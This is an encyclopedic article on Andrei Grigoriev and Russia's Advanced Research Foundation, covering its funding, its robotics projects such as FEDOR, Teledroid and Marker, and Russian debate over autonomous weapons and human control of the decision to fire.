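# Andrei Grigoriev, Russia's Advanced Research Foundation and military AI

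## Who Grigoriev is and what the Advanced Research Foundation does

Andrei Ivanovich Grigoriev is a retired Russian lieutenant general who in early 2013 became the first general director of the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI, from the Russian Фонд перспективных исследований), a state body that pays for risky research of possible military value. Journalists often call it "the Russian DARPA", after the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Under Grigoriev, the foundation backed the humanoid robot FEDOR, the ground robot Marker and other work on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). Russian news agencies regularly asked him about the machines and their future, and foreign writers have often quoted his 2016 forecast of war fought by operators and machines.

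President Vladimir Putin appointed Grigoriev director around the end of January 2013. Dmitry Rogozin, then the deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry, said it had been hard to find someone with broad technical knowledge who was also a "fireball" with a sense for the newest ideas. According to *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Rogozin credited Grigoriev with some success in creating weapons prototypes. This suggests a technical career in weapons development, though the article names no weapons or earlier posts. Alexander Golts, a prominent Russian defence journalist, told the newspaper he had heard nothing noteworthy about the new director.

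The state news agency TASS still quoted Grigoriev as chief executive in February 2021. An undated entry in OpenSanctions, a database of people and organisations under sanctions, lists Maksim Vakshtein as FPI's general director. It also links Grigoriev to the foundation, but gives no start or end date for either man. Vakshtein has probably succeeded Grigoriev, whose position at the end of 2026 remains uncertain.

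### Why Russia created the foundation

Putin sent the bill on the foundation to parliament in June 2012. Rogozin, who had lobbied for the idea, presented the bill to the lower house in July. He said the foundation's sole purpose was to close a gap with the West in advanced research after twenty years of stagnation in Russian military science and the defence industry. The foundation came into being that October.

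The law is broader than Rogozin's account of it. According to Siberian Federal University's summary, *Принят закон о Фонде перспективных исследований* ("Law on the Advanced Research Foundation Passed"), FPI supports high-risk research for defence and state security that aims at qualitatively new results, which may be military, technological or even social and economic. The foundation's description of its functions, reproduced in English by the business-support site spbtech.ru, starts with forming a scientific view of potential threats to national defence, their causes and ways to remove them. It then lists finding and testing new ideas, choosing the main directions for high-risk research, and turning selected ideas into projects and financing them.

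FPI advises the state as well as paying for research. In March 2018, for example, it announced that it had prepared proposals on AI standards for the Russian Ministry of Defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a survey by CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy. The foundation wanted Russian work on AI to follow four lines: image recognition, speech recognition, the management of autonomous systems, and support for weapons over their working life, including maintenance and logistics.

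### Oversight, money and the choice of projects

A board of trustees heads the foundation. The president appoints its members, and the board appoints the managing directors and proposes a candidate for general director. TASS reported in January 2013 that Putin had named fourteen of a planned fifteen trustees, with Rogozin as chairman. The foundation was to be a non-profit organisation funded entirely from the state armaments programme, and the Russian state would hold the rights to its results. It was to have up to 100 staff in its first years.

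A year later the foundation had only 30 people, about a third of the number it wanted, as Panin reported in *Weapons Research Agency Strives To Rival U.S. Counterpart* (2014), and Putin was urging the management to hurry. A more recent, undated count puts the staff at 240. State funding for 2014 was 3.3 billion roubles, then about $100 million, up from 2.3 billion the year before. The 2013 figure is doubtful, because The Moscow Times had put that year's budget at only 150 million roubles when Grigoriev was appointed, though the smaller sum may have covered just the start-up costs of an office and the first staff. Either way, by its second year the foundation had passed the 3 billion roubles a year that Rogozin had set as a floor for later growth. Its 2014 funding was roughly 0.2 percent of Russian military spending, which Panin puts at 1.5 trillion roubles that year.

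By January 2014 FPI had taken up 12 main projects out of about 1,000 proposals from companies and the general public. RUSSOFT's undated article *Russia hopes to create robots with artificial intelligence within 7-to-10 years* gave a later total of 49 approved projects, 26 of them under way. In it the FPI manager Sergei Garbuk explained that projects begin in discussions with the defence industry, law enforcement agencies and civilian companies. Unlike open calls, which bring in outsiders, talks with established defence firms tend to bring in what those firms already do. Igor Korotchenko, editor of the magazine *National Defense*, complained to Panin that most of the early projects rested on past research. Putin was more satisfied and, according to Kremlin.ru's transcript (2016) of a January 2016 meeting on the foundation, credited it with having developed a system for selecting new high-technology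 ideas that the defence industry could use.

### From laboratory to army

FPI's slides *О Фонде перспективных исследований* ("On the Advanced Research Foundation"), with data up to 2023, give the fullest description of its working rules. The foundation offers several forms of support, the smallest worth up to 3 million roubles for no more than a year and the largest up to 2 billion roubles over two or three years. Depending on the form of support, applicants defend their plans before the management board, a scientific and technical council or the board of trustees. It takes two to six months to get from application to contract.

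The slides give progress in technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a working system in use). Exploratory work is supposed to take an idea from level 2 to level 3, roughly from a concept on paper to a first proof that it can work. A full project then takes it to level 6, a demonstrator that engineers can try out in realistic conditions. FPI's job normally ends there. A level 6 machine may perform well at a test range and still lack what an army needs to field it, such as a production line, spare parts, trained crews and an order from the ministry.

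Much of the research takes place in laboratories that the foundation sets up and directs. It recruits specialists by competition, with a preference for the young, and pays them well by local standards. The base wage is the highest of several averages, including those for the host enterprise, the industry and the region. Researchers can earn bonuses of 30 percent for good work on the project and 10 percent for intellectual property. The host enterprise may charge no more than 10 percent for overheads and takes no profit. Under these rules, more of the money goes to researchers and less to the managers of defence plants, but a company has little reason to take part unless it expects a licence or a state order afterwards.

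When a project ends, FPI transfers the rights free of charge for defence and security needs. It can also sell them, license them commercially or put them into a company as capital. According to FPI's slides, there were 878 "results of intellectual activity", the Russian legal term that covers inventions, software and designs, for the years 2013 to 2023. Of these, 253 went to federal ministries, agencies and state corporations, and 514 were licensed to other organisations. Another 81 were part of unfinished projects, and 30 were being transferred.

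Nearly nine in ten of these results have passed to others, but the totals don't show how much equipment the armed forces adopted. A result can be as small as a patent, and one robot may yield dozens of patents. The foundation also counts a result as used even if it never reaches a soldier, as long as a ministry draws on it in further research, officials use it in drafting a planning document, or FPI itself uses it in another project.

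### How far the comparison with DARPA holds

The two agencies have similar origins. The United States created what became DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and Russia created FPI because its leaders believed they had fallen behind. Both pay outside teams to try ideas that an ordinary procurement office would consider too uncertain. DARPA belongs to the Department of Defense, whereas FPI answers to the Russian government as a whole, because Rogozin wanted breakthroughs for the Interior Ministry and the Federal Security Service as well as the army. FPI therefore has more possible customers, but unlike DARPA, it is not part of the ministry that buys the weapons.

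When FPI had $100 million a year, DARPA had close to $3 billion, about thirty times as much. DARPA's budget for 2026 is $4.3 billion. Lower Russian wages narrow the gap somewhat, but by far less than a factor of thirty.

Russian critics worried more about people. Golts and Korotchenko said, a year apart, that Russia lacked the community of experts who could recognise a promising idea, a skill that an agency like DARPA depends on. Golts added that most Russian plants had equipment too old to make high-technology products. Korotchenko also complained that DARPA looked 10 to 20 years ahead and Russia three to five, and he thought Russia had no culture of long-term planning. The length of FPI's projects does not prove his point, since many DARPA programmes also end within a few years and a short project can be part of a longer plan. He still called the idea promising and the agency too young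 to judge. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others have since placed the foundation under sanctions.

Tolerance of failure is the hardest part of the comparison to test. The law accepts a high degree of risk, so many projects should be expected to fail. But in January 2014 Putin instructed that projects be ambitious but realistic, with no "sand castles" and no "groundless fantasies", in the words Panin took from the Kremlin transcript. Such instructions from the president give managers good reason to choose safer proposals. A list of abandoned projects would help show how much risk FPI took, but its published totals cover only what its projects produced.

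FPI and DARPA both usually stop at a prototype and then have to persuade someone else to pay for the rest, including procurement. FPI therefore resembles DARPA in purpose and method, but this doesn't establish whether its inventions reach Russian troops at a comparable rate.

### Remote control, autonomy and group control

Robotics had a special place in the foundation. In December 2015 Putin signed a decree creating the National Centre for the Development of Technologies and Basic Elements of Robotics within FPI. As its name indicates, the centre was meant to develop technologies and components that many different robots need.

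Autonomy is the degree to which a machine senses, decides and acts without a person directing each step. When a small tracked vehicle searches a field for mines under remote control, a soldier watches the camera picture, steers and makes every decision from a distance. With a little autonomy, the soldier marks a point on a map and the vehicle finds its own way around the ditches. With more, the vehicle searches the whole field and reports whatever looks like a mine. Group control is software that lets one operator direct several vehicles at once. It divides the field among them and, if one breaks down, gives its strip to another.

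The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. A vehicle can drive itself across a field, as part of a group, while a soldier still decides when to fire every shot. Reports about "autonomous" Russian robots often don't make this difference clear.

FPI has worked along much of this range. In 2015 Grigoriev described a humanoid robot that a person would control from a safe place. According to CNA, the undersea vehicle Vityaz navigated independently at the bottom of the Mariana Trench in May 2020. CNA also reports the foundation's view that the operator's role in ground robots will gradually shrink. Research with Marker included the control of groups and swarms. In TASS's *Marker robotic platform to be updated*, from February 2021, Grigoriev spoke of "second-generation combat robots" that were then still at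 the concept stage. One Russian scheme sorts robots into three generations: remotely controlled machines, semi-autonomous ones, and ones that learn and act on their own. If Grigoriev was using that scheme, he saw even semi-autonomous combat robots as a future development.

### The record of what he said

Most of Grigoriev's public statements are answers to reporters from two state news agencies, RIA Novosti and TASS. English readers usually see only translated excerpts of a sentence or two, often republished by another organization. RUSSOFT's *Hi-tech firm to create new system of psycho-physical selection for Russian Army* (2020), for example, is a software association's copy of a TASS report in which Grigoriev described tests for choosing military personnel. The spelling of his name varies (Grigoryev, Grigoriyev), as does the foundation's English name.

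Secondhand reports can change the tone of a remark even when they quote it accurately. The Moscow Times (2015) introduced that year's humanoid robot as a "killer robot", but Grigoriev had told RIA that its purpose was "to work in extremely dangerous conditions" under remote control, which could equally describe a rescue robot. The original interviews also have a weakness, because Grigoriev was speaking to state media about projects that depended on state money, in a field where secrecy keeps outsiders from checking much of what officials say. His statements are good evidence of what FPI intended or wanted people to expect, but weaker evidence of what its machines could do.

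In April 2020 the foundation's deputy director, Vitaly Davydov, told RIA Novosti that robots able to act faster and more accurately than people would gradually replace living fighters. Atherton (2020) named Davydov, but its headline, *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia*, did not, so a reader who remembers only the headline could easily credit the prediction to the foundation's better-known director.

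## Grigoriev's forecast of war fought by operators and machines

Grigoriev made his best-known prediction in an interview with RIA Novosti on 6 July 2016. The state broadcaster RT quoted him in English the same day in *War machine* (2016): "Future warfare will involve operators and machines, not soldiers shooting at each other". He expected powerful robot units to fight on land, in the air, at sea, underwater and in outer space as part of large reconnaissance-strike systems. He said the soldier would "gradually turn into an operator" and leave the battlefield.

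A reconnaissance-strike system links sensors, commanders and weapons so that a force can hit a target soon after finding it. A drone might spot a gun behind a wood and send the gun's position to a command post, which passes it on to the nearest weapon in range. Grigoriev forecast that robots would both spot targets and fire on them, with people at consoles at some point between the two steps.

English-language coverage made the change sound closer than his words did. RT reported in its opening sentence that he had also said conventional soldiers' days on the battlefield were numbered, but in the quotation he said the change would happen "gradually" and gave no date. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, ran the remark about operators and machines in a July 2016 bulletin, directly after a passage on humanoid robots that would run, jump and pilot small vehicles. A reader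 could easily think the humanoids would replace soldiers, but the remarks that RT quoted from the July interview don't mention humanoids.

### Infantry in the meantime

Grigoriev did not expect infantry to disappear soon. He told RIA Novosti that people would keep a role on the battlefield until robotised warfare became a reality. FPI was already looking beyond Ratnik-2, a new version of the Russian infantry outfit Ratnik ("Warrior"), to a project called Legionnaire. It would give the infantryman new firearms and communications and better protection from bullets and shrapnel, so that he could "feel comfortable in any environment".

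He had discussed such equipment at greater length in an interview with Maxim Starchak and Oleg Demidov, published in April 2015 in PIR Center's *Security Index*, a Russian journal on international security. The journal introduces Andrei Ivanovich Grigoriev as FPI's general director and a lieutenant general in the reserve, so he is clearly the same man. It also lists his doctorate in technical sciences and honorary professorship at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology.

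The title translates as "The Defender of the Future Megaproject: Looking to 2030". The date comes from plans for soldiers' equipment, not from a forecast of war in that year. Ratnik was then reaching the troops, and the Defence Ministry had only just started on Ratnik-2. FPI was thinking about the generation after that, which Grigoriev provisionally called Ratnik-3 and hoped to finish by 2025–2030. It would combine very strong, light and fireproof materials with accurate long-range weapons, and it would be based on the "unconditional value" of soldiers' lives and health.

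Grigoriev was planning infantry equipment for 2030, so he presumably expected infantry to still be fighting then. Together, the two interviews suggest that he thought soldiers would leave the battlefield some time later, though this is an inference from his plans and he may have had no particular year in mind.

Later Russian plans also kept the infantryman on the battlefield, with better protection and, in some cases, drones. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *'Special Outsider'* reported that in February 2019 Sergey Abramov of the state corporation Rostec announced work on a fourth generation of Ratnik, with an exoskeleton and software links to very small drones. Rostec planned to start issuing a third-generation outfit, Sotnik ("Centurion"), in place of Ratnik in 2025, according to Janes' *Russia slated to field Sotnik soldier gear in 2025*. The Emirati magazine Al Jundi calls the fourth generation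 Legionnaire and describes composite armour meant to stop shrapnel flying at up to 670 metres a second.

### The case for taking soldiers off the battlefield

In the passages RT translated, Grigoriev predicts how war will change but hardly explains why. Others in and around FPI gave reasons, the most important being to save soldiers' lives. In August 2013, three years before Grigoriev's interview, an unnamed FPI representative described a "soldier of the future" project that would move a person as far as possible from enemy fire and give him control of robots fighting in his place. The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers* (2013) reported that the project would be implemented after 2020.

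Atherton quoted Davydov's April 2020 argument that robots could act faster, more accurately and more selectively than people, so they might hit fewer wrong targets. Machines can also work where people die quickly or can't go at all, such as in a minefield or on the seabed. Four months before Grigoriev's forecast, Russian sappers had taken Uran-6 mine-clearing robots to the Syrian city of Palmyra.

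These reasons support one another. Suppose a commander needs to know whether the enemy holds a street. Infantry sent to check may be killed, so the commander waits, or shells the whole street to be safe. With a robot, the commander can look at once, risk only the machine and fire only at what it finds. An army that can scout without risking soldiers will act faster than one that can't, and its rivals will feel pressure to copy it. People in Moscow were already discussing that pressure. In the same month as the interview, Kozyulin (2016), in *Military Robotics in the United States, China and Russia*, wrote of the start of an "undeclared competition" among the three countries.

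The argument still depends on several conditions, the first of which is a reliable link between operator and machine. An enemy can jam the signal or attack the software. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, a study for the US Army, cites Russian military analysts who worried in 2020 about malware, viruses and false commands, including an order to self-destruct. They thought ground robots without protection against such attacks could not search for or identify targets. They also wanted AI on board the robot to organise its defence. If the link fails, the machine has to stop or carry on alone. Heavy jamming therefore pushes designers towards more autonomy, and soldiers who have been moved to consoles may have less and less control over the machines.

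Machines must also understand what they see. Vadim Kozyulin of PIR Center and Albert Efimov, who ran the robotics centre at the Skolkovo innovation foundation, found that military robots could not weigh many circumstances at once, fully grasp their surroundings or adapt to the unforeseen, according to the foundation's *Vadim Kozyulin and Albert Efimov on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016). Both men still expected robots to save soldiers' lives and possibly reduce collateral damage. A remote operator can make up for poor machine perception by watching the camera, but only while the link works and only for as many cameras as one person can follow.

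The other difficulty is that if every robot needs its own operator, plus mechanics and spare parts, an army moves people away from the front without needing fewer of them. Much then depends on how many machines one person can direct. *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotisation of the Battlefield"), a March 2026 presentation from the Russian think tank CSR North-West, predicts that an army's reach will grow exponentially once it overcomes the barrier of "objects per operator". The machines must also be cheap enough to lose. Thomas cites a 2017 article in a Russian army journal that forecast robots would make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025, a share that few armies could reach with expensive prototypes.

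The operator also has to be safe. If enemy drones or missiles can reach the control post, the soldier has only moved to another part of the battlefield.

### Unicum and the work of one operator

Unicum, a software package for group control, shows how one person might direct many machines. It was developed by the United Instrument Manufacturing Corporation, a Russian defence company, not by FPI, and was announced by the company in October 2015. *War machine* describes Unicum in the report on Grigoriev's interview, but as background from RT, and none of the remarks quoted there suggests that he brought it up.

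The Unicum software can run a group of up to ten robots. If an operator orders ten robots to search an industrial district, Unicum gives each one a role and a task and picks one to act as the group's "commander". According to Thomas, it can also send the robots to the most favourable positions without further orders and have them search for targets. Once they detect one, the operator is responsible for the attack.

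The operator in this example no longer steers, chooses positions or looks for the enemy, and only decides whether to attack. The value of that decision depends on how much time and information the operator has. If ten robots each report one target a minute, the operator has six seconds for each and may start to approve whatever target appears on the screen. With one report an hour, the same person could study the picture, ask for a second view and refuse.

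Grigoriev's "operator" could be someone who drives a single vehicle by camera, approves targets for ten robots, or sets a task in the morning and reads the results at night. In the last case, the weapon may be fully autonomous even though it has an operator.

### What Grigoriev said about AI and the decision to fire

In the passages that RT translated in July 2016, Grigoriev talks about robots and operators without mentioning AI, drone swarms or who decides to fire. His phrase "robot units" implies that machines would fight in groups, but he doesn't say how they would coordinate.

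In the 2015 PIR Center interview, Grigoriev was asked about an "artificial mind" as good as a human one. He answered that the work was making considerable progress and gave the example of a brain-computer interface. In September 2014 FPI's operators had steered a quadcopter through a maze and in open space with electrical signals from their brains, while walking about and talking to observers. This was a new way for a person to control a machine, but it did not show that the machine could think. Grigoriev was sceptical about foreign progress and suspected that the abilities of Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, might be exaggerated, because big corporations seeking state orders were excellent at promoting themselves.

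In the same interview he came closer to describing an autonomous weapon than he did in 2016. He argued that the first country to adapt autonomous technology to the Arctic would have an advantage in the contest for its resources. He had in mind unmanned underwater drilling rigs, and autonomous underwater robots that guard installations, watch the surrounding waters, and detect and destroy a potential enemy. FPI aimed its research in this field at those tasks. Davydov had used almost the same words in October 2014, when he spoke of machines for "detecting, tracking and, if necessary, destroying a potential enemy", according to Interfax's *Combat robots to protect Russian oil and gas infrastructure in Arctic* (2014).

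Neither man said whether a person would approve the attack. Getting that approval is harder underwater than on land, because radio barely penetrates seawater and a robot far below the surface may have no quick way to contact its operator. Grigoriev's 2016 forecast included war underwater, where operators have particular trouble staying in control.

Later he spoke mostly about navigation and cooperation. In July 2019 he told TASS that the ground robot Marker was a platform for testing autonomous control, group interaction and artificial vision. Its control system could plot a route and avoid obstacles by itself. In February 2021 he told TASS about plans to test how ground robots would work with drones and special forces, which still put people on the battlefield alongside the machines. In these statements he neither called for nor ruled out ground robots that choose their own targets.

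Official practice at the time was more definite. According to a 2019 article in a Russian military journal, cited by Thomas, only a human working by remote control had the authority to open fire. A year earlier, the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had implied that Russian forces already had remotely operated combat machines. He also said that serial production might begin in 2018, according to Bendett's *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots* (2018).

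### FPI's four areas of AI work

Reports on the AI proposals that FPI made to the Defence Ministry in March 2018 do not quote Grigoriev. The proposals' four areas cover much of what a war fought by operators and machines would need.

Image recognition helps a reconnaissance-strike system find its targets. In January 2019, FPI's press service described software that would spot aircraft and vehicles in satellite pictures and determine their type, according to TASS's *Russian research agency to design AI-based technology for decoding satellite images*. Speech recognition could let an operator give orders by voice or help analysts sort through recorded conversations.

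Control of autonomous systems comes closest to Grigoriev's robot units. *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (Bendett, 2018) reported that FPI was using the tracked robot Nerekhta as a test bed for AI and for cooperation with other ground and air machines. Service-life support could mean software that predicts when a gearbox will fail or where a unit will need spare parts. An army with thousands of robots would depend on such software.

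Under a ten-point plan from the same year, which the American Foreign Policy Council (2018) published in English, FPI, the Russian Academy of Sciences and two government bodies were to propose a system for assessing whether "intellectual technologies" met given requirements. For a weapon, these might include a limit on how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank in particular weather conditions.

Bendett estimated that Russia's annual domestic investment in AI was probably only about 700 million roubles ($12.5 million), roughly a fifth of what FPI alone had received in 2014 for all its research. He also judged that Russia was behind the United States and China in its work on drone swarms.

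### How FPI's other officials saw it

Grigoriev's operator is a soldier who has moved to a console, but FPI's deputy director, Sergei Garbuk, imagined a program that could operate the console as well. In May 2015 he told RIA Novosti that Russia could show a first advanced AI system in seven to ten years (2022 to 2025). The system could run military hardware, pick terrorists out of a crowd or direct air traffic, according to Sputnik's *He'll Be Back* (2015). RUSSOFT quoted Garbuk as calling it a "man-made operator" that would replace people in solving difficult problems.

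In a radio interview in October 2015, Igor Denisov, another deputy director, used the word "robot" broadly, for remotely controlled platforms as well as systems that make decisions automatically or with incomplete knowledge of their surroundings. Thomas reports from the same interview that the ideal was a fully autonomous machine that thinks like a person, but that military systems had not yet reached it and worked under human control. By July 2017 Denisov was talking about research on groups of autonomous sea robots for the navy. He told Sputnik (2017) that the reason was the length of Russia's maritime borders, about 38,000 kilometres. These robots would watch places that the navy has too few people and ships to cover, rather than replace soldiers under fire.

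In March 2017 Alexei Kononov, a senior expert at the foundation, promised a complete list of "rules of conduct" for combat robots by the end of the summer. His explanation in Sputnik's *Robocode* (2017) describes a unified system for testing robots on the ground, which would take account of their behaviour in autonomous mode, security and computer technology. Such rules could make robots safer by keeping those that behave unpredictably in tests away from troops, but they would not settle who decides to fire.

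Alexander Filippov, the head of FPI's AI centre, reported in May 2026 that a developer supported by the foundation had built a neural network that lets a drone hit a moving target autonomously. www1.ru's *Drones begin to be equipped with computer vision technologies* (2026) explains "autonomously" as without a signal from navigation satellites. The word can therefore describe either a drone that follows a target selected by a person or one that finds a target by itself.

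### Russian doubts and the diplomatic position

Russian sceptics mostly questioned the timing. In February 2016 Pavel Popov, a senior Defence Ministry official, spoke of a programme to introduce combat robots able to act independently, in special units with a single control system. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016) quotes him alongside the military expert Viktor Murakhovsky, who agreed that Russia was actively developing robots but saw no chance of a serious leap forward until AI had advanced. Armen Isaakyan, then head of the drone maker Kronstadt, told TASS in May 2017 that drone swarms would undoubtedly come, but that it was too early to talk about them, except perhaps in secret programmes. Vasily Burenok argued for battlefield robots in a 2025 article for the journal *Armament and Economics*, but he also listed scientific problems that researchers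 still had to solve.

Dmitry Rogozin, whom Putin had made chairman of FPI's trustees, feared that people might give a machine the right to strike back in a nuclear war. He told students in Tomsk this three months after Grigoriev's interview, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike* (2016). His objection to delegating that decision is compatible with wide use of robots elsewhere.

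Russian diplomats accepted that people should keep control of weapons but saw little need for a new treaty. In 2018 Bendett quoted the official position as the "inadmissibility of loss of meaningful human control". He thought the Russian debate was moving towards a rule that a person must take part in every lethal decision, partly because hackers might disable AI weapons or turn them against Russian troops.

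Andrei Grebenshchikov of the Foreign Ministry had addressed the legal side of the argument at a round table on combat robots, excerpted in PIR Center's *Unrecognized threats of military robots* (2017). He doubted that existing law was inadequate, arguing that international humanitarian law, if states observed it strictly, already limited the development and use of such weapons. He pointed to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before attacking.

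Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted states to begin discussing a preventive ban on fully autonomous weapons. She judged weapons by whether a person had meaningful control over the decision to kill in each attack. Efimov called the fears somewhat premature because he found it hard even to imagine robots choosing their own targets with the AI of the time. Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, complained that the debate was still about whether an operator controlled such systems remotely and left out full autonomy.

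Wareham's test requires more than having an operator present. A group of robots under Unicum could pass it if the operator had enough time to judge each target. The underwater robots Grigoriev described in 2015 would pass only if someone approved each attack, and he did not say that anyone would.

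## What FEDOR and Marker were meant to do and what they did

The two best-known robots that FPI backed under Grigoriev are the humanoid FEDOR and the ground vehicle Marker. Android Technology, a Russian robotics company, developed both with the foundation. In 2015 Grigoriev gave a date by which the humanoid would run. He was more careful about Marker, which he presented as a vehicle for experiments.

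### The promise of June 2015

On 8 June 2015 Grigoriev told RIA Novosti that, "according to our plans", a humanoid robot would be able to run and clear an obstacle course by the end of the year. It would work in dangerous conditions under remote control. RT's *Russian combat android will be able to run* (2015) translates his term for it as "combat robot-android", so the military label came from him, not from journalists. But he added that it was not designed to "run around with a rifle", because tracked and wheeled platforms were better suited to that.

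Grigoriev also announced that FPI had finished its brain-computer interface, which its operators had used to steer a quadcopter in 2014. FPI was preparing to hand the interface over to government agencies, and he said federal bodies had already asked about receiving the intellectual property. He therefore meant that the research was over, not that an agency was using the device. The interface does not seem to have become part of the humanoid, whose operators wore a suit that tracked their body movements.

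Several reports together show that the robot in this statement became FEDOR. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Terminator-Style Killer Robot to Learn to Run* (2015) identified it as the machine Putin had seen that January at TsNIITochMash, a weapons institute outside Moscow. It had ridden a quad bike round a track there and fired five good shots at a target, all under an operator's control. TASS called this robot Avatar, and ROOM's *Roscosmos to send Humanoid AI robot to ISS this week* (2019) gives Avatar as FEDOR's earlier name. The robot that flew in 2019 had been considerably modified because the original was not designed for space.

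On 19 July 2016 Davydov, FPI's deputy director, admitted that Avatar had not yet completed the obstacle course. According to TASS's *Tests of Russia's Avatar humanoid robot postponed till 3rd quarter of 2016* (2016), the foundation had moved the tests from late 2015 to spring 2016 and then to the third quarter. Davydov attributed the delays to several problems and to FPI's decision to make the "exam" harder. A harder exam might explain the later delays, but the robot was supposed to be able to complete the original course by December 2015. Meanwhile the robot was learning to drive on a test bench, where it turned the steering wheel, changed gear and automatically recognised the roadway and its markings.

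Running was even harder. AFP reported in *Russia terminates robot Fedor after space odyssey* (2019) that footage from shortly before the 2019 flight suggested FEDOR needed support just to stand up.

### How FEDOR copied its operator

FEDOR, short for Final Experimental Demonstration Object Research, was 180 centimetres tall, weighed 160 kilograms and had five fingers on each hand. Its operator wore a rigid exoskeleton fitted with sensors, joints, motors and a head-mounted display. When the operator bent an elbow, the sensors measured the movement and sent the data to a laptop, which made the robot's arm move the same way. Yevgeny Dudorov, the executive director of Android Technology, explained the choice of a suit in *FEDOR* (2019), published in *The New Defence Order. Strategy*. He said a joystick would also work, but less precisely, and could hardly give the operator a natural sense of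 an object's weight and shape.

The robot could also perform a limited set of actions by itself. In orbit, however, its developers relied on the copying mode for safety.

FPI started FEDOR as a rescue project called "Salvager", on instructions from the Emergencies Ministry. Rogozin wanted a universal android that could serve as a doctor, a rescuer and a military sapper, according to TASS's *Russian advanced military robotics technology presented to prime minister*. In 2017 he published pictures of FEDOR shooting with both hands, then insisted that Russia was "not creating a Terminator". Dudorov said the Emergencies Ministry had proved unready to develop uses for humanoid robots in the near future. So the company offered its results to the nuclear corporation Rosatom and the space agency Roscosmos.

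### Sixteen days in space

Roscosmos launched FEDOR from Baikonur on 22 August 2019 under the name Skybot F-850. It sat in the pilot's seat of an uncrewed Soyuz capsule but did not steer. According to DW's *Russia sends robot named Fedor into space* (2019), the robot read out the rocket's telemetry, and the flight also tested the rocket itself, a Soyuz-2.1a due to carry crews from the following year.

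Two days later the capsule came within 100 metres of the International Space Station (ISS), but the automatic docking system could not hold it steady, and it retreated to a safe distance of 300 metres. DW's *Russian robot Fedor's capsule fails to dock* (2019) reported that Russian controllers suspected a fault in the station's KURS rendezvous system and planned to have the two Russian cosmonauts replace a signal amplifier. The capsule docked on 27 August. The robot was only a passenger, so the delay had no bearing on how well it worked.

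On the station, the cosmonaut Alexei Ovchinin complained that it took more than a dozen attempts to switch FEDOR on, and suggested hitting it with a hammer. In one video the robot held a drill shakily until Ovchinin took the drill away. It also handled a towel and plugged electrical connectors together, according to Interfax's *Robot FEDOR returns to Korolyov* (2019). The capsule brought it back to Kazakhstan on 7 September.

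Android Technology gave two assessments of FEDOR within a week. On 6 September its director of space robotics, Igor Sokhin, announced that the robot had completed all its planned sessions, six of them aboard the station. He added that fears about controlling it in weightlessness had not come true, according to Interfax's *FEDOR robot's scientific program completed* (2019). On 11 September Dudorov told RIA Novosti that FEDOR could not do its intended job of replacing people on spacewalks, where its long legs were of no use, and would not fly again.

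Both men could be right, because the flight programme was much narrower than the job and consisted mostly of fine hand movements inside the station. FEDOR's legs stayed locked throughout the trip, and it was not programmed to grip the handrails that cosmonauts use to move about. The flight therefore gave some evidence that a person could control the arms in weightlessness, but did not test whether the robot could travel along the outside of a spacecraft.

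Rogozin, by then head of Roscosmos, and Android Technology's managers made most of the public statements about the flight. Reports on it do not quote Grigoriev, and it is unclear what he thought of the result.

### Teledroid, the successor without legs

Roscosmos launched FEDOR's successor, Teledroid, on 24 November 2026 aboard the cargo ship Progress MS-36, which docked with the ISS two days later, according to RIA Novosti's *Грузовик "Прогресс МС-36" пристыковался к МКС* (2026) ("Cargo ship Progress MS-36 docks with the ISS"). The control equipment had arrived in September, and the cosmonauts Pyotr Dubrov and Anna Kikina had begun installing it by late October, as ABC Color's *Teledroid* (2026) reported.

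Android Technology built Teledroid as a torso with arms, to be mounted on the outside of the Russian segment while the cosmonauts stay inside. Interfax's *Russian cosmonauts begin spacewalk training with robot assistant* (2026) describes three control modes. In copying mode, the robot repeats the movements of a cosmonaut wearing a suit and virtual reality goggles, much as FEDOR did. In supervisory mode, the cosmonaut gives a spoken order, such as to pick up a hammer, and the robot carries it out using machine vision. The third mode is automatic.

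Kikina told the state news site Vesti that many jobs outside the station are routine, such as fastening carabiners, removing locks and joining connectors. Dudorov wants the robot to prepare the work area before a spacewalk and clean up afterwards, so that people go out only for critical operations, according to TASS's *Russia's Teledroid robot to be sent to ISS in 2026* (2026).

None of this has happened yet. The crew must first carry out dozens of tests inside and outside the station, and Roscosmos head Dmitry Bakanov expects Teledroid to start work in the first quarter of 2027, Sputnik reported.

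### Marker as a test platform

Work on Marker began in March 2018. According to Army Technology's *Marker Anti-Tank UGV, Russia*, the project produced five vehicles, two on tracks and three on wheels. Grigoriev told TASS in July 2019 that engineers were testing the two tracked ones.

A test platform is a vehicle that lets engineers change one part and keep the rest. They might fit a new camera, then drive the same course again to see whether the vehicle recognises obstacles sooner. Melanie Rovery explained in Janes' *Russia's FPI unveils Marker armed UGV* that Marker's open information architecture was meant to let engineers add technology without rebuilding the vehicle.

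The tracked version she described had a remotely operated turret with a Kalashnikov machine gun and two anti-tank missiles. An operator could control it from a distance, or it could work beside a soldier and fire at the target the soldier chose through the sight of their own weapon.

A later turret design carried the observation unit in the centre and weapons on either side, each with its own drives. The robot's chief designer, Alexei Bogdanov, said in TASS's *Russia's advanced combat robot can simultaneously strike targets with various weapons* (2021) that this let it fire different weapons at the same time. He said it was fast and accurate enough to hit small drones as well as ground targets. Marker could also launch its own group of small reconnaissance drones, according to MilitaryLeak's *Russian Marker experimental UGV autonomously runs 30 km over rugged terrain* (2021).

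### Marker's trials

FPI held shooting tests at an army training ground in the Chelyabinsk region in August 2019. A year later Grigoriev announced more driving and firing tests, this time jointly with Defence Ministry units (TASS, *Russia's top brass to hold firing tests of latest combat robot*, 2020).

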